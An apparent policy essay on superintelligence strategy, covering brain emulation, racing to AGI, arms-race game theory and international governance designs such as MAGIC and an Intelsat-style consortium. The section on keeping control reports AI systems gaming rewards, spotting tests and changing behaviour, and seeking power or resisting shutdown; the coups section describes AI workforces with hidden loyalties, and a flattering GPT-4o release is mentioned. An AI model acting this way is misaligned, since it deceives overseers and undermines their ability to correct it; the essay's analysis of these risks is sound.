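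Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the cost with today's methods would probably be higher.

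Brain emulation faces scientific obstacles as well as financial ones. No one has recorded every signal from at least 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Brain wiring diagrams usually lack the chemical detail that determines how strongly neurons affect each other, and scientists don't know how much of that detail an emulation needs. Simulations on large computer clusters have approached the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and no data from a real person's brain, which they would need to emulate that person.

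Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and no state appears to be racing to develop it. Software does most of the tracing in brain mapping, so AI helps brain mapping much more than brain mapping now helps AI. A breakthrough in emulation therefore seems more likely to follow advanced AI than to precede it.

### What copyable minds would do to power

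If emulation came first, copying people would change economies quickly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines companies copying a few hundred of the most productive people billions of times. Wages fall to roughly the cost of running a copy, and the economy doubles every month or so. A country that started even a year ahead would be twelve doublings ahead, making its economy about 4,000 times larger, if it could keep up that pace and keep the technology to itself.

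Copying would matter to armed forces too. A government could train one excellent emulated hacker and run 10,000 copies the same day. At a hundred times human speed, each copy would do a year's thinking in under four days. In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies that trusted each other and would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would have little fear of the betrayal that makes human conspirators hesitate. Shulman thought this could make it easier to override everyone else's values, but also to solve global coordination problems.

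Whether brain emulation would upset the balance between states may depend on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, and destabilising if thieves can easily take it. An attacker who seized a rival's data centre could use it to run more of its own emulated soldiers and engineers. Publishing emulation research would make the technology safer by spreading its benefits if computers can be secured, but openness may be more dangerous if they can't.

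Eckersley and Sandberg also think earlier emulation would be safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They add, less confidently, that it may be better to scan brains before fully understanding them. Scans of many different people could then be ready to run once the last obstacle was overcome, so that the only emulations would not be copies of one person.

Much of this now applies to AI. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, without scanning a brain. The main difference is that an emulation would start with human motives. That is reassuring only if its owners chose the person well and didn't alter the copy.

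### Which technology should come first?

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. The order can matter even if no technology is stopped for good. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it arrives a year before an engineered virus than a year after. Steering development can therefore be useful even if, as a common objection holds, any feasible technology will be built eventually.

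It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) points out that Bostrom's original paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could reduce the risks of nanotechnology. Brain-computer interfaces are just as hard to classify, because they might help people keep up with AI or give governments and companies power over people's minds. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since an imperfect ban can still help, just as a lock helps against most burglars.

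Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* applies the idea to human enhancement, and Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the arguments on each side. Enhancement is a route to superintelligence and could therefore be dangerous, but it could also help people work out how to control AI. Smarter researchers would presumably build AI sooner as well. Bostrom answers that intelligence helps most with problems that people can't solve by trial and error, and that controlling the first superintelligence may be one of them. This is a reasonable case for enhancement if superintelligent AI is fifty years away, but it has little practical force if the AI arrives before enhanced children are old enough to do research.

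Bostrom is more doubtful about promoting emulation. Emulations would be easier to understand than an alien AI, but they would probably build AI eventually, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions. Anna Salamon made a similar point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She said that emulation is not a stable resting point, though it may help people build safe AI.

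Pursuing emulation could also backfire, because brain research might reveal enough about how the brain learns for someone to build brain-inspired AI first, without the human motives that made emulation attractive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and brain-inspired AI carries a 30% risk. Emulation carries a 5% risk, and emulations who then build AI run a further 10% risk, for a total of 14.5%. In that case, promoting emulation raises the overall risk once the chance of getting brain-inspired AI instead exceeds about 35%.

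Nobody knows how likely brain emulation research is to speed up AI development. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, argues that emulation projects could release dangerous knowledge about the brain's algorithms. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research may not help AI much, because researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it works. They are probably right about scanning. But the stimulation experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues want are designed to find out how circuits work, so they carry more of this risk. The risk matters less than it did in 2014, since companies have built very capable AI with little help from brain maps.

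### De Garis's war and the human guardian

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts a war late this century over whether to build superintelligent machines, which he calls artilects, short for artificial intellects. "Cosmists" want to build them, and "Terrans" want to stop this, if necessary by killing the Cosmists before the machines are ready. "Cyborgists" want to become artilects by adding parts to themselves, and the Terrans see them as just as alien as the machines. De Garis expects billions of deaths, partly because he extrapolates from the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon.

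That extrapolation is weak, because no war since 1945 has come close to the toll of the Second World War. The dispute he foresaw exists, but both sides have supporters in every country and neither has an army. His argument would be much stronger if governments took sides. A state committed to a halt would then have the same motive he gives the Terrans to launch a preventive attack, in this case on a state determined to build.

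Turchin and colleagues look for ways to prevent any dangerous AI from arising anywhere, and several of their options rely on upgraded humans:

- a superintelligence built around one person, through implants or emulation
- a network of enhanced people linked by neural interfaces
- people genetically modified for higher intelligence
- a swarm of many emulations
- a single emulation who runs on very fast hardware and prevents anyone else from creating a superintelligence

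Turchin and colleagues call the last an "AI king" and admit that the idea is controversial. An AI king would already have human values, but American and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to agree on whose brain to scan. Turchin and colleagues also warn that creating an AI to suppress all others might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. China would presumably be just as alarmed if that AI were an emulated American.

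All these options also face the problem of the two transitions, because a more powerful AI that no longer needs humans could emerge inside the system. Turchin and colleagues would rely on a police force of AIs to prevent that. They list research on emulation among the approaches that seem safest to extend to the whole world, but concede that the technology does not exist, so emulation is a poor plan for governments that may face superintelligence soon.

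### Is transhumanism itself the danger?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism when *Foreign Policy* asked writers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea. He argued that equal rights rest on a shared human nature that matters more than differences in talent or looks. If some people became superior by design, they might claim superior rights, and people in poor countries would be least able to keep up. He also thought our good and bad traits were too closely linked for anyone to improve one without risking damage to another.

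Bostrom replied that societies already give equal rights to people with very unequal abilities, and could do the same for enhanced people. His argument works fairly well inside a country with strong courts, but is less convincing between countries, since no court can make a much more capable nation treat a weaker one as an equal.

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect transhumanism directly to the pursuit of AGI. They group it with six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace the group's ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In their view, these movements promote a utopia for a few while AI harms people now. They object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and recommend AI with a narrow, defined purpose.

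Critics of the article reply that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and that the acronym groups together people who disagree. Many effective altruists want to slow AGI down, while others work at the companies building it. Those companies also expect to make a great deal of money, which would be enough of a motive without any philosophy. Gebru and Torres's objection about testing is stronger than their historical argument, and a government could accept it without taking a view on transhumanism.

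Most transhumanists today reject the coercion of the old eugenics and defend enhancement as a matter of individual choice. Military competition would make that position harder to maintain. Around 2000, the American armed forces court-martialled soldiers for refusing the anthrax vaccine. A government that believed a rival was enhancing its troops might also make brain implants compulsory.

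## Should one country try to get there first?

A government that can't wait for enhanced scientists and doesn't want to rely on threats of sabotage could try to build superintelligence before anyone else. People who recommend this for the United States usually talk about winning a race, but a country can have a lead without racing. It has a lead if its best AI is ahead of everyone else's. *Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if the aim of reaching AGI first drives most of its decisions about advanced AI. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The United States already has a lead, so it has to decide how hard to try to extend it and how to use it.

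### The case for a national lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known argument for racing. He expects superintelligence soon and believes China could still get there first. He also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence would never fall. It could use AI to watch every citizen and put down any revolt, and if it also dominated the world, nobody outside could intervene. If he is right, a democracy that holds back risks other people's freedom as well as its own.

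Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI*, but they first try to make the strongest case for it. Earlier AGI would bring cures and economic growth sooner, and an intelligence explosion could turn a small head start into a large one. Slowing AI down could also slow research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend. Researchers may need to study very capable systems before they can learn how to align them, and may need AI to do much of the research. OpenAI at one time planned to build an automated alignment researcher.

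In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission turned this case into a proposal for a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison is less encouraging than the commission presumably intended, because the original project began as a race against a German bomb and continued after American investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

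The case for racing is strongest if China would race regardless of what the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain of that, answering that nobody can be certain and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. Their answer seems right given how little evidence there is so far that China is racing, but it leaves open what the United States should do if the evidence changed.

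### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would make superintelligence safer, because the leading country could give up part of its lead to do extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion, when the danger would be greatest.

Suppose that the United States is nine months ahead of China when its AI becomes able to take over most AI research. It stops making its AI more capable for six months and puts its researchers and chips to work on alignment instead. What is left of the lead depends on what China does:

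| What China does | American lead after the six-month pause |
|---|---|
| Continues at its earlier pace, without stealing anything | 3 months |
| Steals research worth four months of progress before the pause | China is 1 month ahead |
| Steals nothing, but works 50% faster during the pause | None |

American leaders would not know which row of the table described their situation. A president who suspected a theft might cut the pause to a month or cancel it, so a nominal lead might add very little safety.

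Racing for the lead could also leave less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Suppose the last stretch before the pause would take two years at an ordinary pace and one year in a race. The United States would lose twelve months of safety work to gain six. That could still be worthwhile if a month of alignment research at the end achieved more than two earlier months. It might, since researchers would have better systems to study and AI to help them. But the work also includes passing laws, building institutions and negotiating with China, which better AI does much less to speed up.

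A pause also helps only if alignment can be solved before the leading country loses its lead. A nine-month lead could be enough to avert catastrophe if the work takes six months, but no plausible lead is long enough if it takes ten years.

Even after a successful pause, the United States would have a safe superintelligence while China was perhaps three months from building an unsafe one. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The safety argument therefore depends on a decisive strategic advantage almost as much as the argument about dictatorship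 does. Without that advantage, the United States could still offer China its alignment methods, but it wouldn't need to win a race to do that.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American government would choose to use its lead this way. They note that in early 2025 the Trump administration moved to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of those working on AI. A president who had justified the programme by the need to beat China would find it hard to stop with China a few months behind.

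### Amodei's slower lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has tried to combine keeping a lead with more caution. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the unrivalled position the United States held when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slowing down while keeping a lead over China.

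Whether those two aims are compatible depends on how fast China advances. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and slows to half its pace. If China doesn't slow down, it catches up in two years. If chip controls also halve China's pace, the United States stays just as far ahead. Amodei has long supported strict chip controls, so his position is consistent, but it works only if those controls remain effective for as long as the slowdown lasts, or if China slows down voluntarily.

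China would have little reason to hold back if the result were lasting dominance by the United States and its allies, like the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that statements in favor of such dominance give the Chinese and Russian governments clear grounds to worry about their own security. Both governments could more easily join an American slowdown if the United States said convincingly what it would not do with its lead.

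Amodei's company would also gain from staying ahead of Chinese competitors, which is a reason to judge the argument separately from the person making it. He may still be right, and a call to slow the whole industry could hurt Anthropic's business a good deal.

### Would a faster race be a clearer one?

In her chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for moving quickly. She worries about the uncertain period before AGI arrives, which could last for decades because she expects AGI in 15 to 30 years. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

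Kreps assumes that governments could track each other's progress through published test results and the size and energy use of data centres. She admits that a country might be at a disadvantage if it were open while its rival kept secrets.

Kreps supports fast progress but not a race to national dominance. She says countries should treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Her argument would fail if AGI did give its first owner a decisive advantage, because the clarity she hopes for would then mean one side learning that it had lost. It also depends on a low chance of losing control of AGI. She mainly discusses technical failures in which people put too much trust in mistaken outputs, but faster development would do much more harm if the systems might also resist correction.

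### Is a race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, makes the most direct argument against racing. It accepts two assumptions that supporters of racing need: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. It then argues that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous.

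They start with the risk that China would attack the American project before it was finished, and see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- **China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- **The United States keeps its progress secret.** A project this large would be very hard to hide.
- **China thinks it can win.** In that case the race is close, and the United States has no spare months to spend on safety.

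The last point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner. A lead long enough to allow careful alignment work may also be long enough to make China desperate. The lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the results, but preventing the theft may leave China with no way to stop the project except sabotage or an attack.

This argument has a gap, however, because governments don't have to be sure about superintelligence to race for it, and racing is far less risky than attacking a nuclear power. Suppose both governments think there is a 30% chance that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. That may be enough to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but not enough to justify risking a nuclear war. If so, governments could race without attacking each other, which would fit Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the probability of a preventive attack.

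Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control is harder to rebut. An AI able to defeat every army would threaten the survival of its own country if it stopped obeying. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they show with an example how a self-interested government might accept the risk. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad, building it is the better choice for them.

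The conclusion changes quickly if dominance by China is less bad than human extinction. Suppose that China would face the same risk of losing control, and would dominate the United States if it kept control. The United States should then hold back if Chinese dominance is less bad than the following share of extinction:

| Risk of losing control | 20% chance that China builds it | 50% chance that China builds it |
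|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 11% |
| 2% | 8% | 2% |

Someone who considers Chinese dominance a quarter as bad as extinction should therefore hold back in the top left case and build in the other three. Much of the disagreement about racing is over these two probabilities. Aschenbrenner's conclusion is reasonable for people who expect to keep control and believe that China will certainly race, but not for people who doubt both.

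The table also assumes that superintelligence would certainly give China dominance. If the chance of that were only 30%, the United States should hold back in the top left case even if dominance were as bad as extinction. (An AI too weak to give China dominance would probably also do less damage out of control, so the real effect would be smaller.)

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid this choice because the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, the United States would have less reason to build superintelligence if inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to 5%.

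### How hard is it to keep control?

Rendall and colleagues explain why the risk of losing control might be substantial. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can also see from training that a system did what they wanted, but not why, so it may behave differently once it is in use. Testing is getting less reliable too, because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

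A system that is out of control could be dangerous without hating anyone, because more power and resources would help with almost any goal, and so would preventing people from switching the system off. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though they were not only considering superintelligence, and such AI could emerge without taking over. The researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

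Rendall and colleagues count this as the third danger of a race, alongside being overtaken and causing a war. They think a race would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Such cooperation might improve the odds that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it. The United States could also be overtaken and lose a race it had helped to start, since at most one country can win.

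Miles Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection gives evidence that competition already makes developers less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their published safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies that once held models back for months were giving outside testers days or weeks by 2025. Brundage doubts that better testing fully explains this change, because the companies keep releasing models with problems they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

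Brundage has sometimes forecast faster progress than occurred. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, yet OpenAI's leading model still failed some debugging tasks in September 2026. His evidence about companies doesn't depend on those forecasts or on a decisive advantage, but it mostly concerns commercial competition. A single national project would end the pressure that domestic competitors create, but rivalry with China might replace it.

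Safety research itself becomes less useful in a race. Much of it consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these tests help only if a developer can stop after a bad result. They also argue that alignment would solve just one of five risks. The other four are:

- someone using obedient AI to dominate the world
- a preventive war
- a series of disruptions that society can't recover from
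- people gradually handing control to AI because each step seems to pay

Suppose that each of the five risks has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that racing doubles each chance to 10%. The total risk then rises from 23% to 41%. Solving alignment completely would remove the risk of losing control, but the total would still be 34%. These numbers are invented, and well-aligned AI could help with the other risks, but the example shows why someone who considers loss of control unlikely might still oppose a race.

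### Who would control the winner's AI?

The United States could win the race, keep control of its AI and still stop being a democracy. A small group normally needs the help of many soldiers, police officers and officials to seize power, and any of them might refuse. AI could do much of their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the heads of AI projects, political leaders or military officials might exploit this. As Fearon summarises it in the Perry World House and RAND collection, they could create an AI workforce loyal to one person, hide that loyalty, and perhaps give the workforce control of robots and drones.

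Aschenbrenner hopes the United States can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" who wrote its constitution. The Framers divided power among people who would need each other's cooperation, but a president or chief executive with a loyal AI workforce would need much less of it. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing such a system takes political and legal work as well as engineering, and a fast, secret project would leave little time for public debate.

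Katzke and Futerman trace this danger to a decisive advantage over other countries, but people plotting a coup only have to overcome resistance at home, and a nuclear deterrent doesn't protect citizens from their own government. AI could therefore make a coup possible long before it could defeat China. The danger remains even if the AI stays under control. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is more useful to an aspiring dictator than one that might disobey, so progress on alignment could make a coup easier.

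A country can lead in AI without a single national project. If several companies and government agencies had AI of similar strength, one group would find it harder to use its own AI against the rest. A Manhattan Project would concentrate the best systems, the chips and the secrets in one place, under a few people. That might reduce the corner-cutting between companies that worries Brundage, but it would increase the danger of one group using its AI against everyone else. Fearon makes the more basic argument that if superintelligence really gave its owner nearly unlimited power, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could be sure of holding even their own leaders to account.

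### Preparing without trying to win

RAND researchers published two strategies in 2026 that depend less on who finishes first. In one, AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller propose relying on resilience and defences against new weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and its leaders to have as many options as possible afterwards.

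This approach has the advantage of not relying entirely on one forecast. If AGI takes another twenty years, protected data centres and better defences will still be useful, while a crash programme might have wasted most of its money. Like Mazarr's plan, the strategy would help much less if China gained a decisive advantage first. It would also do little about loss of control during development, because it doesn't change the pace of progress.

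Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could itself help a country win. He uses other RAND researchers' list of five contests: developing AGI, using AI in the economy, leading the world market, using AI for military and intelligence work, and avoiding a large-scale AI disaster. Reaching AGI first would win only one of these. The benefits of advanced AI would then arrive over many years, and accidents and misuse would reduce them.

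Jackson expects accidents to be common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many closely connected parts, because nobody can foresee every way that small failures will combine. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to systems already like this. They have leaked private information and deleted companies' code. In a survey of companies using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

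A country that starts later could end up ahead if it is better prepared. Suppose that country A begins using advanced AI two years before country B, and that each gains 100 units of benefit a year from it. A loses 40 units a year to accidents and misuse, while B loses only 20. Eight years after A started, both have a total net gain of 480 units, and B is ahead from then on.

This only works if A's two-year lead doesn't give it a decisive advantage, which it could use to stop B from catching up, and if both countries survive their accidents. Jackson deliberately concentrates on futures between abundance and catastrophe, which seem likely enough to deserve their own strategy, but a government that followed only his advice would have no plan for Aschenbrenner's worst case or Rendall's.

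## Could countries build superintelligence together?

A government that fears losing a race to build superintelligence, but also fears being careless in order to win, could try to build it jointly with other countries. Proposals range from a single laboratory run by many governments to an ordinary company whose shares anyone can buy.

### Bostrom's case for collaboration

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the outcome could depend heavily on how closely AI projects work together. *Superintelligence 28*, notes from the online reading group on his book, lists the benefits he expects. Teams that aren't racing can take more time and precautions, share ideas about safety, and avoid damaging conflicts. More people would also share in the gains. Bostrom thinks countries may accept sharing more readily than one might expect, because people value extra wealth less as they get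 richer. Two equal rivals should then prefer a guaranteed half of the gains to a 50% chance of all of them. That could change if superintelligence gave the rich something new to buy, such as much longer lives.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, points out that competing teams hide their discoveries about making AI more capable as well as those about safety, so collaboration could speed up both kinds of research. Suppose two projects each do 10 units of capability research and 5 of safety research a year, and superintelligence takes 100 units of capability research. Working separately, each gets there in ten years with 50 units of safety research. If they pool everything and never duplicate work, they get there in five years, still with only 50. Pooling makes them safer if they share only the safety research, or if the joint project pauses capability research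 at 90 units while safety research continues. It can safely pause only if no rival is close behind.

Bostrom thinks countries should start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. But few governments take superintelligence seriously that early, so he suggests beginning with a "common good principle", which says that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. The principle is easy to accept because it commits nobody to anything specific. One participant in the reading group predicted that everyone would support it until somebody gained an advantage.

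Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same notes, objects that many of Bostrom's proposals assume the last steps to superintelligence are easy. Bostrom thinks an international project might need almost complete isolation from the world. That could be worthwhile for a short, dangerous period. But if progress took decades of small steps, the project would have to keep its researchers isolated all that time while commercial AI improved outside.

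### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, that year's Acheson-Lilienthal report expressed doubt that inspectors could police atomic work done by individual countries. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need.

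Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* explains that the authority's control would start at the mines, countries would stop developing atomic bombs, and inspectors would investigate violations. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch added fixed penalties for offences such as illegally owning a bomb, and a rule that no country could use its UN veto to escape them.

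The two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. By then the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and abandoned its own bomb programme, so it would have had no bomb if the United States broke its word. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, with controls to follow. The United States would then have given up its monopoly without knowing whether Stalin was building a bomb in secret.

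The Soviet Union would not surrender its veto either. It abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, 1946, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. According to the US Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

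Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons from these years for other technologies. They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be weak and cynical. Extracts from their study in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* add that the world had already seen what atomic bombs did to cities. A future technology may give no such warning before governments have to negotiate.

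AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make agreement easier. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to disarm first, although the United States would have to give up some of its lead. Rivals also share an interest in not losing control of it. But restricting a key input would work less well for AI. An authority that owned every uranium mine would have controlled something every bomb needs. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but better software reduces the number a project needs.

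Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked that way since 1957. Partial enforcement is a less comforting model for AI, because the world has so far survived nine nuclear-armed states under that system but might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

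### Four designs

A "CERN for AI" would be modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund and run together. Its members could be Western allies or nearly every country.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go further and propose a single legal developer of advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. They would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies at first, and later by tracking chips as well. MAGIC would try to build provably safe systems that match existing ones before attempting anything more capable, and would stop if it failed. The paper does not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

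The third model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone but preferred a joint one, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by serving poorer countries. Members invested in Intelsat and earned returns. Within five years, it covered every continent.

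Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a plan with nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need permission to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The author describes the plan as a work in progress and is sure that many details are wrong.

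In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) now offers a model much closer to the present situation. One or more companies would develop AGI under a government's rules, and people and governments around the world, including rivals, could buy shares. He argues that property law already exists and is well tested, while a new international body would take years to set up.

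| Design | Who controls it | Who may join | Outside projects | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Member governments | Western allies, or nearly all countries | Continue unless a separate treaty stops them | Members |
| MAGIC | Member states | In principle, every country | Illegal above a compute limit | Members, on equitable terms |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member governments, with the United States holding most votes | Other countries and large companies can invest | Members need permission; other countries that don't comply lose AI-related trade | Investors, with a small share for all countries that comply |
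| Open global investment | Company boards, shareholders and the host government | Anyone able to buy shares | Continue unless governments restrict them | Shareholders, and the public through taxes |

Bostrom also defends his model as fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide today. The difference is modest, and a project that every country owned in proportion to its population would be far more equal than either. Bostrom replies that the people who now hold power and money would be unlikely to agree to such a project.

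### Dividing the votes

The original Intelsat gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever.

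In Forethought's plan for AGI, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that comply with the rules, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

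This protects the allies less than it seems to, because companies could buy equity but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, just over two-thirds. The only check on the United States would then be the requirement for the founders' agreement, and the plan's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

In Bostrom's model too, investors' share of the profits can differ from their share of the votes. His example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If one share in a thousand were in the top class and the rest were in the bottom class, the top-class shareholders would have just over half the votes. Foreign investors could then receive almost all the profits and still be outvoted every time. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that ideally both profits and votes should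 be spread widely.

### What would China get?

China would not be a founder in Forethought's plan, but it could invest. If it complied without investing, it would still get a share of the 10%, half of which is divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive about 0.9% of the equity. If the project's yearly profits reached ten times today's world output, China's share of them would equal about half of its current GDP.

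That is a lot of money, but it would not make China safe. Its government would have to stop its own most advanced projects and rely on a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Bostrom thinks that shares would not currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, but might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He also notes that some people care about their position relative to others, and that growth cannot improve everyone's relative position.

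### Members who leave with the knowledge

A member country has the most reason to leave when the project is nearly finished and the country could complete the work alone. Forethought's plan tries to prevent this by encrypting the model and dividing it among the founders, so that nobody could unlock it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

One known method for this, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and six determine a curve of the form

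$$y = k + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

If each of the nine founders holds one point on the curve, any six can combine their points to work out the key *k*, but five learn nothing about it.

This protects a stored model but not a running one, because a computer has to decrypt the model to use it. The country hosting the data centre could send in soldiers and copy the decrypted model. The plan therefore gives all the founders access to kill switches and puts half of the data centres outside the United States. Bostrom suggests a related safeguard for his company, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send them a regular signed message. The host might find a way to disable either safeguard, but doing so would delay it and give the other countries some warning.

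Researchers who leave would also take their knowledge with them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose dividing the work so that few people understand all of it, threatening leakers with prison, and banning former staff from similar projects. These rules bind individuals, but a government that left the consortium could immediately put its returning scientists to work on its own project.

Members may also want to change the terms later. The United States quickly got its large vote in Intelsat by promising to renegotiate, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. Forethought's treaty would require a new agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If takeoff lasted two years, superintelligence would arrive long before the five years were up, and the United States might then have little reason to give up votes.

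### Leaks

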